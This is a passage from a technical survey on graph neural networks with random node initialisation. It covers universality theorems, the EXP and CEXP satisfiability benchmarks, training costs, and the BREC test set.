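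The theorem also doesn't show that training can find suitable weights. The weights in the proof would be hard to reach by the usual methods, which adjust each weight according to how a small change would affect the error. In the ten-node example, $\sigma$ is flat at every coordinate of a node's code for 199 out of 200 random values. A small change to the first layer's weights then has no effect on that node, so training gets almost no information about how to improve them. Other weights may represent the same function and be easier to find. Grohe regards this as mainly a question for experiments.

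Finally, the theorem guarantees a network only for a fixed $n$. The network for ten nodes contains no description of a larger graph, so when the codes consist of zeros and ones, it outputs "no" for every graph with eleven or more nodes. A larger $n$ requires a new network with more codes (20 million for a thousand nodes at the same $\delta$). Nerem and colleagues note that such constructions also need unbounded numerical precision as graphs grow.

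### A named architecture

Abboud and colleagues prove that suitable AGGREGATE, COMBINE and READOUT functions exist for each $f$, but they do not fix an architecture in advance. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, do so with the permutation-equivariant neural network, or PENN. Let $x_v$ be the features of node $v$, including its random value, and let $a_{uv}$ be the features of the edge from $u$ to $v$. One layer computes, for each node $v$,

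$$\rho\Big(x_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} \phi(x_v, a_{uv}, x_u),\ \sum_{w \in V} \alpha\big(x_w, \sum_{u \in N(w)} \psi(x_w, a_{uw}, x_u)\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho$, $\phi$, $\alpha$ and $\psi$ are ordinary feedforward networks. The second argument of $\rho$ is a message from the neighbours, and the third is a global readout. GIN and several other common designs are special cases, at least approximately.

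A single layer is enough for universality. The proof uses no logic and instead assembles a complete table of the graph:

1. Divide the possible random values into $M$ intervals and use the number of the interval as the node's identifier. With high probability all identifiers differ.
2. For each edge, $\psi$ writes the edge's features into the cell of an $M \times M$ table that belongs to the identifiers of its two ends.
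3. For each node, $\alpha$ adds a row with the node's own features. The sum over all nodes then contains the whole graph.
4. $\rho$ deletes the unused rows and columns, computes $f$ from what is left, and returns the value for node $v$.

The direct message $\phi$ is not needed and can be zero. Nearly all the computation happens in $\rho$, which has to compute $f$ from a full description of the graph. Naming the architecture therefore makes the theorem more concrete but doesn't make $f$ easier to compute, since $\rho$ may have to be enormous.

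The theorem by Gonon and colleagues covers many more functions than the one by Abboud and colleagues. Abboud and colleagues prove theirs for invariant functions on undirected graphs without features, and mention that it extends to equivariant functions and, if $f$ is continuous, to weighted graphs. Gonon and colleagues allow directed graphs with a fixed number of nodes and any number of real-valued features on nodes and edges. The function can be invariant or equivariant and need only be measurable, a very broad condition that allows jumps, such as a function that is 1 when some edge weight exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

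In return, the guarantee is weaker, because the probability $1 - \delta$ now refers to a random graph and a random draw together. The network may therefore be wrong on a rare set of graphs in every draw. For continuous functions with all features between 0 and 1, the error stays below $\varepsilon$ for every graph and every draw if the random values are a random shuffle of fixed, distinct identifiers, because no two nodes then share an identifier.

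Gonon and colleagues also prove universality for the average of a network's outputs over any fixed number of draws. They choose a network accurate enough that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the outputs for all the draws are within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, so their average is too. The proof does not show that averaging improves accuracy. They suggest that averaging might keep trained networks from depending too much on particular random values, but they report no experiments.

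### How fast the network grows

For smooth functions, Gonon and colleagues bound the size of the four feedforward networks. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1 and $f$ has continuous, bounded derivatives up to order $q \geq 2$. For a given $\delta$ and number of nodes, there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that each component needs at most

$$c_1 \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \text{ layers} \quad \text{and} \quad c_1\, (1/\varepsilon)^{c_2/(q-1)} \big(\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\big)^2 \text{ non-zero weights.}$$

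With probability at least $1 - \delta$, a single random initialisation gives an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on all graphs at once. The required depth grows slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases, and smoother functions need fewer weights.

The problem is the constant $c_2$, the largest number of inputs to any of the four components, because the inputs to $\rho$ include the whole $M \times M$ table. For $n$ nodes, the proof takes $M$, the number of identifiers, to be at least $2n^2/\delta$. For ten nodes and $\delta = 0.1$, that minimum is 2,000, the same as the number of codes in the earlier example. With $M = 2{,}000$, one feature per node and one per edge, $c_2$ is 4,006,003. For $q = 2$, halving the permitted error multiplies the main factor in the bound by $2^{4{,}006{,}003}$, a number with more than a million digits.

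Shuffled identifiers need only $M = 10$, which reduces $c_2$ to 133, but halving the error still multiplies that factor by about $10^{40}$. Gonon and colleagues hope that their bounds will help practitioners choose an architecture. The bounds are upper limits, so much smaller networks may work, but bounds this large are no use for choosing the number of weights.

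## The EXP experiment on random initialisation (2021)

The universality theorem does not establish whether training finds weights that make use of random values. Abboud and colleagues built a dataset, EXP, to test this, because higher-order networks had only slightly outperformed ordinary ones on the usual benchmarks. EXP consists of 600 pairs of graphs. The two graphs in each pair have opposite labels, and 2-WL can separate them but 1-WL cannot. A message-passing network without random inputs therefore scores exactly 50%.

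### Formulas as graphs

Each graph in EXP encodes a logical formula, and the task is to predict whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula consists of clauses joined by "and". A clause is made of literals joined by "or", and a literal is either a variable $x$ or its negation $\bar{x}$. For example, $(x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge (\bar{x}_0 \vee \bar{x}_1)$ is true when exactly one of the two variables is true.

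The graph has two nodes for each variable, one for $x$ and one for $\bar{x}$, joined by an edge. It also has one node for each clause, with an edge to each literal in that clause. The only node feature indicates whether a node is a literal or a clause. It does not indicate which literal in each pair is negated, but this does not affect satisfiability, because exchanging $x$ and $\bar{x}$ throughout a formula only reverses the value of $x$ in each satisfying assignment.

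Every graph has two separate parts, a core and a random part. The core determines whether the formula is satisfiable, and it differs between the two graphs of a pair. The random part is the same in both.

### The smallest core

The smallest core has four variables and eight clauses. The general formulas in the paper's appendix contain a small indexing error. With that corrected, the two versions are:

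| Clauses | Unsatisfiable core | Satisfiable core |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | $\bar{x}_0 \vee x_1,\ \ \bar{x}_1 \vee x_2,\ \ \bar{x}_2 \vee x_3,\ \ \bar{x}_3 \vee x_0$ | $\bar{x}_0 \vee x_1,\ \ \bar{x}_1 \vee x_0,\ \ \bar{x}_2 \vee x_3,\ \ \bar{x}_3 \vee x_2$ |
| Opposite values | $x_0 \vee x_3,\ \ \bar{x}_0 \vee \bar{x}_3,\ \ x_1 \vee x_2,\ \ \bar{x}_1 \vee \bar{x}_2$ | the same four |

The clause $\bar{x}_0 \vee x_1$ means that if $x_0$ is true, so is $x_1$. In the unsatisfiable core, clauses of this form link $x_0$ to $x_1$, $x_1$ to $x_2$, $x_2$ to $x_3$, and $x_3$ back to $x_0$, so all four variables must have the same value. But the other clauses require $x_0$ and $x_3$ to have opposite values, and likewise $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no assignment satisfies every clause.

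The satisfiable core cuts the chain into two halves. Now $x_0$ must equal $x_1$, and $x_2$ must equal $x_3$, but the two halves can take different values. Setting $x_0$ and $x_1$ to true and $x_2$ and $x_3$ to false satisfies all eight clauses.

In both cores, every literal occurs in exactly one chain clause and one opposite-values clause. A literal node therefore has three neighbours: its negation and two clause nodes. A clause node has two literal nodes as neighbours. Each graph has eight literal nodes, eight clause nodes and twenty edges. Colour refinement starts with one colour for literals and one for clauses. The first round splits neither colour, so refinement stops without separating the graphs.

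The two graphs differ in their cycles of length five. The unsatisfiable core contains the cycle

$$x_0 \;-\; (x_0 \vee x_3) \;-\; x_3 \;-\; \bar{x}_3 \;-\; (\bar{x}_3 \vee x_0) \;-\; x_0.$$

Such a cycle forces the value of one variable. Whether $x_3$ is true or false, one of these two clauses can only hold if $x_0$ is true. The core has four such cycles, which force $x_0$ and $x_2$ to be true and $x_1$ and $x_3$ to be false. That violates the clause $\bar{x}_0 \vee x_1$.

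A five-cycle needs a chain clause and an opposite-values clause on the same two variables. The satisfiable core has no five-cycles because its chain clauses connect variables within one half, while its opposite-values clauses connect variables in different halves. A five-cycle has treewidth 2, so by Dvořák's rule 2-WL separates the cores, just as it separates decalin from bicyclopentyl.

### Larger cores and added noise

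The general core has $2n$ variables, with $n$ equal to 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16, 24 or 32 nodes. The unsatisfiable version has a single chain through all the variables, and the satisfiable version has two chains of $n$ variables each. The other clauses require the first and last variables to have opposite values, as well as the second and second-last, and so on. At every size, the unsatisfiable core has exactly four five-cycles and the satisfiable core has none.

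To make learning harder, Abboud and colleagues added a second formula to each pair, which shares no variables with the core. They built it in four steps:

1. Generate a random planar graph with 12 nodes (for 500 of the pairs) or 15 nodes (for the other 100), in which the nodes form two groups and every edge runs between the groups.
2. Turn the larger group into variables and the other into clauses, and choose at random which variables to negate in which clauses.
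3. Split any clause with more than five literals and remove redundant clauses.
4. Keep the formula if it is satisfiable, and otherwise start again.

This part is always satisfiable, so the core alone decides the label. It is also identical in both graphs of a pair, so 1-WL still cannot separate them and 2-WL still can. It may contain five-cycles, in which case a network cannot classify the graph just by checking for them. Nerem and colleagues report that the full graphs have 32 to 64 nodes.

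To classify a graph in EXP, a network only has to recognise whether its core is one of three unsatisfiable graphs or one of three satisfiable ones. Wang and Zhang criticise this lack of variety. Abboud and colleagues cite the general hardness of satisfiability as one reason why EXP is challenging, but a network does not have to solve the general problem for this task.

### The networks and the test

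Abboud and colleagues used a GCN with eight message-passing layers and 64 coordinates per node. Its readout takes the maximum of each coordinate over all nodes and passes the result to a small neural network. Eight layers are enough for information to travel all the way around a five-cycle.

The plain GCN starts from a learned vector for each node type. The version with random node initialisation (RNI) fills all 64 coordinates with random values, so it receives no node types. That matters little in the core, where a node's degree reveals its type. The experiment compared four distributions for the random values: a standard normal, a uniform between −1 and 1, and the Xavier versions of both, which adjust the spread to the network's dimensions.

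The comparison also included three higher-order networks:

- PPGN, with eight blocks and 400 coordinates for each pair of nodes.
- 1-2-3-GCN-L, a hierarchical network that passes messages first between nodes, then between pairs and finally between triples. It uses only some of the triples, to save memory.
- 3-GCN, which works on triples only but uses all of them.

The experiment used ten-fold cross-validation to measure accuracy, which splits the data into ten parts and trains ten networks, each tested on a different part. In the released splits, each fold has 972 graphs for training, 108 for validation and 120 for testing. Both graphs of a pair are always in the same set, so no network is tested on a graph after training on its partner.

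| Network | Separating power in theory | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | at most 1-WL | 50% |
| GCN with RNI | beyond 1-WL | 96.6% to 98.0%, depending on the distribution |
| PPGN | 2-WL | 50% |
| 1-2-3-GCN-L | a local relaxation of 2-WL | 50% |
| 3-GCN | at most 2-WL | 99.7% |

The GCN learned to use the random values. With the best distribution, it misclassified about 24 of the 1,200 graphs over the ten folds, compared with about 4 for 3-GCN. All four distributions worked well, but only after careful tuning and much longer training than 3-GCN needed.

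In return, the GCN uses far less memory. For a graph with 50 nodes, each GCN layer stores 50 vectors of 64 coordinates, or 3,200 numbers. A 3-GCN layer stores one such vector for each of the 19,600 sets of three nodes, or 1,254,400 numbers.

Random inputs do not help without message passing. *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) reports a score of 50% on EXP for a network that takes random inputs, processes each node separately and then pools the results, without using the edges. Such a network could not do better, because its output has the same distribution for any two graphs with the same number of nodes. The GCN's success must therefore come from the way the random values spread along the edges.

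### Why two higher-order networks failed

PPGN did poorly on EXP even though 2-WL separates every pair in it. Abboud and colleagues point to a theoretical result that PPGN may need a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the number of nodes to learn the functions that give it the power of 2-WL. On this account, suitable weights exist, but 600 pairs are too few to find them.

Later experiments contradict this explanation. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports 100% test accuracy for PPGN after training on only 400 pairs, fewer than in each fold of the original experiment. Its PPGN was also much smaller, with three layers and about 30,000 weights. The same paper compared the outputs of untrained networks with random weights over 100 runs. PPGN gave clearly different outputs for the two graphs in all 600 pairs, while GCN and GIN did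 so in none. PPGN can therefore tell the graphs apart without training and only has to learn which of them is satisfiable.

Three other papers also give PPGN a perfect score on EXP:

- *From Stars to Subgraphs* (2021);
- *Path Neural Networks* (2023), which lists the network as 3WLGNN;
- *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023), which used ten-fold cross-validation as in the original experiment.

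Papers often copy results for older networks from one another, so these may not all be independent runs. Even so, the 50% in the original table reflects a problem with that set-up. The network's size is a plausible cause, since eight blocks with 400 coordinates are hard to train on about a thousand graphs, but none of these papers tests the effect of size on its own. The original comparison is therefore not evidence that random initialisation beats PPGN on this task.

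The explanation for 1-2-3-GCN-L is different. The model uses only triples of nodes that form a connected subgraph, and Abboud and colleagues say that the cores differ in their disconnected triples. The smallest core has 560 triples, of which only 32 are connected. All 32 are paths, and both graphs have the same number of each kind: 8 with a clause in the middle, 16 with a literal between its negation and a clause, and 8 with a literal between two clauses. Counting connected triples therefore cannot separate the graphs.

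Passing messages between these triples may not help either. In the local version by Morris and colleagues, two triples are neighbours if they differ in one node and the two exchanged nodes share an edge. The cores have no cycles of length three or four, so no two connected triples in a core are neighbours under this rule, and they would exchange no messages with each other. 3-GCN includes the disconnected triples, and its 99.7% accuracy fits this explanation.

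*Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* also tested ChebNet on EXP. ChebNet scales its messages by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the whole graph, a number that ordinary message passing has no access to. This eigenvalue differs between the two graphs in 529 of the 600 pairs, and ChebNet separated exactly those pairs. After training, it classified 82% of the test graphs correctly. Labelling every separable pair correctly would have given about 94%, so ChebNet evidently could not always identify the satisfiable graph in a separable pair.

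### The 2026 repeat

Nerem and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own implementation of the GCN. It again had eight layers with 64 coordinates, took the maximum over all nodes as its readout, and received no node types. They drew the random values uniformly between −1 and 1 and used the released ten-fold splits. They tested one version with all 64 input coordinates random and another with only the first random and the other 63 set to zero, so both had 72,354 trainable weights.

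They then tested the same trained networks with rounded inputs. Rounding replaced each random value by 1/2 if it was positive and by −1/2 if it was negative. They did not retrain the networks, which had only ever received unrounded values. For each fold, they averaged the accuracy of single predictions over 50 random draws:

| Random coordinates | Unrounded values | Values rounded to ±1/2 |
|---|---|---|
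| 64 | 97.90% ± 0.39 | 97.83% ± 0.48 |
| 1 | 98.68% ± 0.17 | 98.62% ± 0.19 |

The figures after ± are standard errors over the ten folds. The result with 64 random coordinates is close to the best result in the original paper. The score with a single random coordinate was slightly higher, consistent with the theoretical argument that one is enough.

Rounding lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in both versions. The nodes of a graph almost certainly still have different vectors when there are 64 coordinates, because $2^{64}$ vectors are possible. But with one coordinate there are only two possible inputs, each shared by about half of the nodes, so the rounded values cannot identify individual nodes. Accuracy still stays at 98.62%, so the trained network does not need a different input value for every node, unlike the network in the universality proof.

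A short calculation shows how two values can still carry information about five-cycles. Give each node $v$ a random value $r_v$ of 1 or −1, and let $A$ be the adjacency matrix. Five layers that sum the neighbours' values turn the vector $r$ into $A^5 r$. Multiply each node's result by its own initial value and add up over all nodes. The expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{v} r_v\,(A^5 r)_v\Big] = \operatorname{tr}(A^5),$$

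because $r_v r_w$ averages to 0 for two different nodes and always equals 1 when $v = w$. The right-hand side counts the walks of five steps that return to their starting node. Each five-cycle contributes ten of them, one for each starting node and direction. The expected total is therefore 40 for the unsatisfiable core and 0 for the satisfiable one.

This sum would classify graphs poorly from a single draw, since its standard deviation is above 150 even for the smallest core. The trained network is right more than 98% of the time from one draw, so it must use a more reliable rule, which the experiment does not identify. It may distinguish nodes by their surroundings. Two nodes that share a value often have neighbours with different values, so a few layers of message passing can give them different vectors.

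## What random initialisation costs in training (2021 onwards)

With random node initialisation (RNI), the GCN came within two percentage points of 3-GCN on EXP, but it took much longer to train. RNI requires more epochs (passes through the training data) and means trying more settings before training succeeds, though each epoch still takes little computation and memory.

### Ten epochs or more than a hundred

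Abboud and colleagues trained 3-GCN for 100 epochs per fold and the GCN for 500. 3-GCN reached its best accuracy after about 10 epochs, while the GCN needed more than 100 at every level of randomisation they tried, from 12.5% of the coordinates to all of them. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, doesn't explain the gap, because 3-GCN and the fully randomised GCN both used 0.0005.

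Their explanation is that the GCN has more to learn. 3-GCN starts from the same vectors every time it processes a graph, whereas the GCN gets new random values each time. The GCN therefore has to learn to use these values to detect structure and to give the same answer whichever values it gets. An update that improves the answer for one draw can make it worse for another.

Abboud and colleagues offered this as an intuition and did not measure the two stages separately, but a later experiment supports it. In *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) trained a similar eight-layer network on EXP with and without a penalty for giving different final vectors on two draws. Both versions reached almost 100% accuracy within 500 epochs, but the one with the penalty got there sooner, as we would expect if much of the training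 time goes into learning to ignore the particular draw.

Training time also varies a lot from fold to fold. For a GCN with half of its coordinates random, the standard deviation of test accuracy across the ten folds rose sharply at first, began to fall only after 100 epochs, and was close to zero after 200. The model learned early on some folds and late on others, but eventually succeeded on all ten. Someone who stopped such a run after 50 epochs could easily have concluded, wrongly, that RNI doesn't work.

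### Memory and time per epoch

On a 50-node graph, a 3-GCN layer stores 1,254,400 numbers, 392 times the 3,200 that a GCN layer stores. Abboud and colleagues call these numbers "parameters", but they are entries in the vectors for triples and nodes, not trainable weights.

Training usually stores every layer's vectors in memory until the weights have been updated. With eight layers and four bytes per number, this takes about 0.1 megabytes per 50-node graph for the GCN and 40 megabytes for a 3-GCN of the same depth.

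By the same ratio, ten epochs of 3-GCN on 50-node graphs take roughly as much computation as 3,920 epochs of the GCN, if computation is proportional to the number of vectors. The GCN needs perhaps 200 epochs, so it uses about a twentieth of the computation. This probably understates its advantage, because 3-GCN also sums over 141 neighbouring triples for each triple, while a node in an EXP core has two or three neighbours.

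For $n$ nodes, the ratio of triples to nodes is $(n-1)(n-2)/6$. If RNI needs twenty times as many epochs, the two methods take about the same computation at 12 or 13 nodes, and message passing takes less on larger graphs. This estimate assumes that the number of epochs does not grow with graph size, which an experiment on graphs of 32 to 64 nodes can't establish.

Elapsed time is a different matter, because a graphics processor handles many vectors at once and a small network may leave most of it idle. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, list running times on the 400 graph pairs of BREC:

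| Method | Total time (seconds) | Size of the weights (KB) |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing with RNI | 401 | 29 |
| The same with a penalty for disagreement between draws | 439 | 29 |
| PPGN | 477 | 90 |
| DropGNN, which deletes random parts of the graph on each run | 926 | 33 |
| OSAN, which processes many subgraphs | 187,023 | 749 |

RNI is hardly faster than PPGN here, and may be slower. PPGN's preprocessing and evaluation times add up to only 203 seconds, less than the printed total, so one of the printed figures must be wrong. The RNI network also drew random values twice per step to make the comparison with the penalised version fair, so plain RNI would need less time. The accuracies of the other methods come from Wang and Zhang, and if the times do too, they may have been measured on different hardware.

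The networks with RNI ran for a fixed 100 epochs per pair, so the times show how long each epoch takes but not how slowly the networks converge. On EXP, convergence took more than 100 epochs.

### Paying for many draws at once

Another option is to average over many draws inside the network, which makes each epoch more expensive but leaves less randomness for training to deal with. Kanatsoulis, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a design of this kind called PEARL. It works in three steps:

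1. Give every node one random number, and repeat this for $M$ independent draws.
2. Run the same message-passing network on each draw, without the nodes' own features, and average the $M$ resulting vectors for each node.
3. Pass the averages, together with the nodes' features, to a second network that makes the prediction.

Averaging over $M$ draws multiplies the first network's computation per epoch by $M$, and its memory use too if the draws run in parallel. Kanatsoulis and colleagues proved that, for suitably bounded weights, $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ draws bring the average within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, regardless of the graph's size. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ the formula gives 1,000 draws, but they used between 30 and 200 in their main experiments.

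PEARL's advantage is clearest on the circular skip-link graphs, where relational pooling had reached a mean accuracy of only 37.6%. The sum of PEARL's averaged vectors differs between the ten classes even when the message-passing network has random, untrained weights, so a simple classifier applied to this sum gets every graph right.

PEARL can also handle very large graphs. On a network of about 38 million nodes from a question-and-answer website, PEARL with 120 draws took an estimated 17 minutes per epoch for one prediction task and 1 minute for another. SignNet, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the graph, took 82 and 26 minutes with the eigenvectors for the eight smallest eigenvalues, and 7 and 8 minutes with those for the eight largest, which take less computation.

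*Sketch-Augmented Features Improve Learning Long-Range Dependencies in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that PEARL often needed more draws on datasets with more graphs, which slowed training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the size of a single graph and the accuracy of an average, not the number of draws that gives good predictions. The same paper points out that random identifiers computed once before training add almost nothing to the time each epoch takes. However, if a graph's identifiers never change, training doesn't push the network to ignore them. Drawing new values also takes little compute, so computing them in advance saves little.

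Repeated draws can also add to the cost after training. Nerem and colleagues consider a test that decides whether two inputs are the same graph by comparing a network's average outputs on them. If the expected outputs for the two possible graphs differ by at least $\Delta$, the test errs with probability at most $\alpha$ once the number of draws per input exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2D^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

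Here $D$ is the largest distance between two random input values, and $L$ bounds how sensitive the output is to those values. With $LD = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, 119 draws are enough. The trained GCN does far better on EXP, where a single draw gives the right label about 98% of the time. For some other pairs of graphs, however, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

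### Settings that make training fail

Abboud and colleagues found the GCN with RNI highly sensitive to the learning rate, the distribution of the random values and the activation function, which is the fixed non-linear function inside each layer. Their main experiments used ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. They repeated the EXP experiment with tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

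| Distribution of the random values | Accuracy with ELU (%) | Accuracy with tanh (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.0 ± 1.85 | 96.0 ± 2.11 |
| Uniform | 97.3 ± 2.55 | 92.7 ± 5.61 |
| Xavier uniform | 97.0 ± 1.43 | 64.6 ± 19.9 |
| Xavier normal | 96.6 ± 2.20 | 63.0 ± 20.9 |

The choice of distribution hardly matters with ELU, but with tanh it determines whether training works at all. A mean of 63% with a spread of 20 points suggests that some folds did well and others badly. For example, the figures would fit three folds that reached 95% and seven that stayed at 50%.

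Decaying learning rates, a common choice that makes updates smaller over time, also worsened convergence for every GCN with RNI. Abboud and colleagues tried them first and dropped them for this reason. They don't explain the effect, but the updates may have become too small before the network got through its slow start.

This sensitivity multiplies the extra training that slow convergence requires, because each setting needs a full run to evaluate. At 500 epochs for each of ten folds, the eight results in the table would have taken 40,000 epochs, while one complete cross-validation of 3-GCN took 1,000.

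### CEXP and partial randomisation

Every pair in EXP needs more than colour refinement, which is unlikely in real data. Abboud and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, CEXP, in which half of the pairs do not. They generated another 600 pairs in the same way as for EXP and altered 300 of them:

1. Discard the satisfiable graph and make a copy of the unsatisfiable one.
2. Add at least three random literals to clauses of the copy, until the formula becomes satisfiable. Each added literal is a new edge.
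3. Remove every added edge that the formula doesn't need in order to stay satisfiable.

Adding a single edge to the graph of the smallest unsatisfiable core can make the formula satisfiable. If the clause $\bar{x}_3 \vee x_0$ becomes $\bar{x}_3 \vee x_0 \vee x_2$, the formula is true when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are false and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true. The clause node then has three neighbours instead of two, so colour refinement separates the altered graph from the original in its first round.

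But the new graph still contains all the nodes and edges of the unsatisfiable core, including its four five-cycles. A network that labelled a graph unsatisfiable whenever it detected that core would classify every unaltered pair correctly but only half of the altered graphs.

3-GCN passed 90% test accuracy on CEXP within 25 epochs. The GCNs with RNI, at every level of randomisation, hovered around 55% for the first 100 epochs, then improved, and converged only after about 200. How well they did in the end depended on how much of the input was random:

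| Network | Unaltered half | Altered half |
|---|---|---|
| GCN without random values | 50% | worse than with partial RNI |
| GCN with 50% of coordinates random | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| GCN with all coordinates random | 91% | below 60% |

Networks with 12.5% or 87.5% of the coordinates random also did very well, so eight random or eight deterministic coordinates out of 64 are enough. The fully randomised GCN scored close to the 100% and 50% of a rule that checks only for the original core.

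Abboud and colleagues attribute the stall near 55% to a conflict between two tasks, since the network has to learn to rely on the deterministic coordinates for the altered pairs and on the random ones for the rest. According to them, full randomisation fails because it removes the node types, which the deterministic coordinates encode.

The learning rate can't explain that failure, since the networks with 87.5% and 100% of the coordinates random used the same one on CEXP. But unlike a fully randomised network, a partly randomised one receives the node types and has some coordinates that start without noise. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Training a network with one random coordinate, the rest set to zero and no node types would separate them. Nerem and colleagues trained such a network, but only on EXP, where the types matter little.

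Node types alone are not enough, because the GCN without random values had them and still struggled on the altered half. Abboud and colleagues attribute this to its being trained at the same time on the unaltered half, which it cannot fit. Training on the altered half alone would have tested both this idea and the explanation of the stall, but they trained only on the mixture.

The 2025 repeat by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also supported the benefit of keeping deterministic inputs. They added 64 random coordinates to the original node features instead of replacing them, and their network with RNI reached almost 100% accuracy on both CEXP and EXP.

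### Training with a quarter of the data

Abboud and colleagues also built smaller versions of both datasets, SPARSEEXP and SPARSECEXP, with 150 pairs each instead of 600. They doubled the training time, to 200 epochs for 3-GCN and 1,000 for the others. All networks needed more epochs than on the full datasets. The GCNs with RNI still reached good accuracy eventually, but their learning curves fluctuated more. They suggest that with fewer graphs, a network more easily fits particular random values and takes longer to learn to disregard them.

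The stall lasted about 500 epochs on SPARSECEXP, five times as long as on CEXP. But SPARSECEXP has only a quarter as many graphs, so the stall was only about a quarter longer when measured in passes over single graphs (150,000 compared with 120,000). The wider swings are better evidence that scarce data make RNI harder to train.

### Agents that communicate

Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested RNI in a setting where training is already slow. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. In the multi-agent version, several agents act at once and exchange messages, forming a graph with agents as nodes and communication links as edges. Morris et al. tested six existing communication methods, adding noise to each agent's observations so that it made up 25% or 75%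 of the input.

In Predator-Prey, a standard task in which agents hunt for prey, there is no particular need to go beyond colour refinement. In Box Pushing, which they designed for the purpose, robots must find out whether they are attached to one large box or to one of two small ones, and colour refinement can't separate the two communication graphs. The scores are the share of successful runs in the first task and the share of boxes cleared in the second:

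| Method | Predator-Prey: no noise | 25% | 75% | Box Pushing: no noise | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| DGN | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| IC3Net | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| MAGIC | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| TarMAC | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| T-IC3Net | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

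In Predator-Prey, where rewards are rare, four methods that had worked well performed badly with 75% noise, and even 25% roughly halved the success of two of them. These are the best scores during training, so a late collapse can't explain the drops. Networks with noise also usually took longer to converge than those without, as they did on EXP.

In Box Pushing, 25% noise raised the average score of every method, but only DGN's gain was large compared with the variation between runs. Agents without noise could do better than chance because most of them have a memory, which lets them alternate between the move for a small box and the move for a large one. This policy eventually clears either box, but more slowly.

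In a third task, identical agents had to take different roles, and fixed identifiers worked better than random values. Four drones with the same observations had to spread out to search a field. When IC3Net's drones always took the action they rated highest, the average distance between them was 7.7 without identifiers, 11.0 with 75% noise and 14.1 with a fixed identifier for each drone.

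## Harder test sets and whether real data need more power (2021 onwards)

Abboud and colleagues built EXP to test whether a network can distinguish any graphs that colour refinement cannot. Its 600 pairs are built from only three pairs of cores, and Wang and Zhang note that most recent networks therefore score close to 100%, while networks that fail score about 50%. Few scores fall in between, so EXP is much less useful for comparing networks that pass.

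A small addition to the input is enough to solve EXP. In *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations*, Li, Großmann and Wolf (2024) gave each node one extra feature, the size of the subgraph within a fixed distance of it. GIN with this feature separated all 600 pairs in EXP but only 41 of the 400 pairs in BREC, the harder test set that Wang and Zhang built.

Other popular test sets have the same weakness. The skip-link data of Murphy and colleagues contain ten different graphs. SR25 has 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes, which 2-WL cannot separate. Most networks score 6.67% on it (one graph in 15), but some that go partly beyond 2-WL score 100%.

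### The 400 pairs in BREC

BREC contains 800 non-isomorphic graphs, arranged in 400 pairs, with up to 198 nodes per graph. Colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs in any pair, so a message-passing network without extra inputs scores zero.

| Group | Pairs | Graphs | Pairs that 2-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | Ten-node graphs that are not regular | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | 50 pairs of ordinary regular graphs, 50 of strongly regular graphs, 40 of two related kinds | 50 |
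| Extension | 100 | Mostly ten-node graphs that defeat particular additions to message passing, such as counts of small subgraphs | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs | 60 |

2-WL separates 270 pairs in total, which leaves 130 that are beyond it. 3-WL also fails on 20 of the CFI pairs.

To find the basic pairs, Wang and Zhang ran colour refinement on 11.7 million graphs with ten nodes, which matches the number of connected graphs of that size. Only 83,074, or 0.7%, ended with the same colours as another graph. Failures are thus rare even among small graphs, in line with the theorem of Babai and colleagues on large random graphs.

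### A test that allows for noise

EXP labels its graphs by satisfiability, but the graphs in BREC have no labels. The test instead asks of each pair whether a trained network gives the two graphs different outputs. For a pair $G$ and $H$ it works as follows:

1. Train a new network on this pair alone. The loss is the cosine similarity of the two output vectors, or zero if that is negative, so training pushes the outputs to point in different directions.
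2. Make $q = 32$ copies of each graph with the nodes numbered at random, and run the network on all of them. A randomised network also makes a new draw on each run.
3. Subtract the output for each copy of $H$ from the output for the matching copy of $G$. This gives 32 difference vectors with 16 coordinates each. Let $\bar d$ be their mean and $S$ their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary.
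4. Compute $T^2 = q\,\bar d^{\top} S^{-1} \bar d$, which is large if the mean difference is large compared with the variation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second set of copies of $G$ in place of $H$.
6. Count the pair as separated only if $T^2$ is above 72.34 for $G$ and $H$ and below 72.34 for $G$ and itself.

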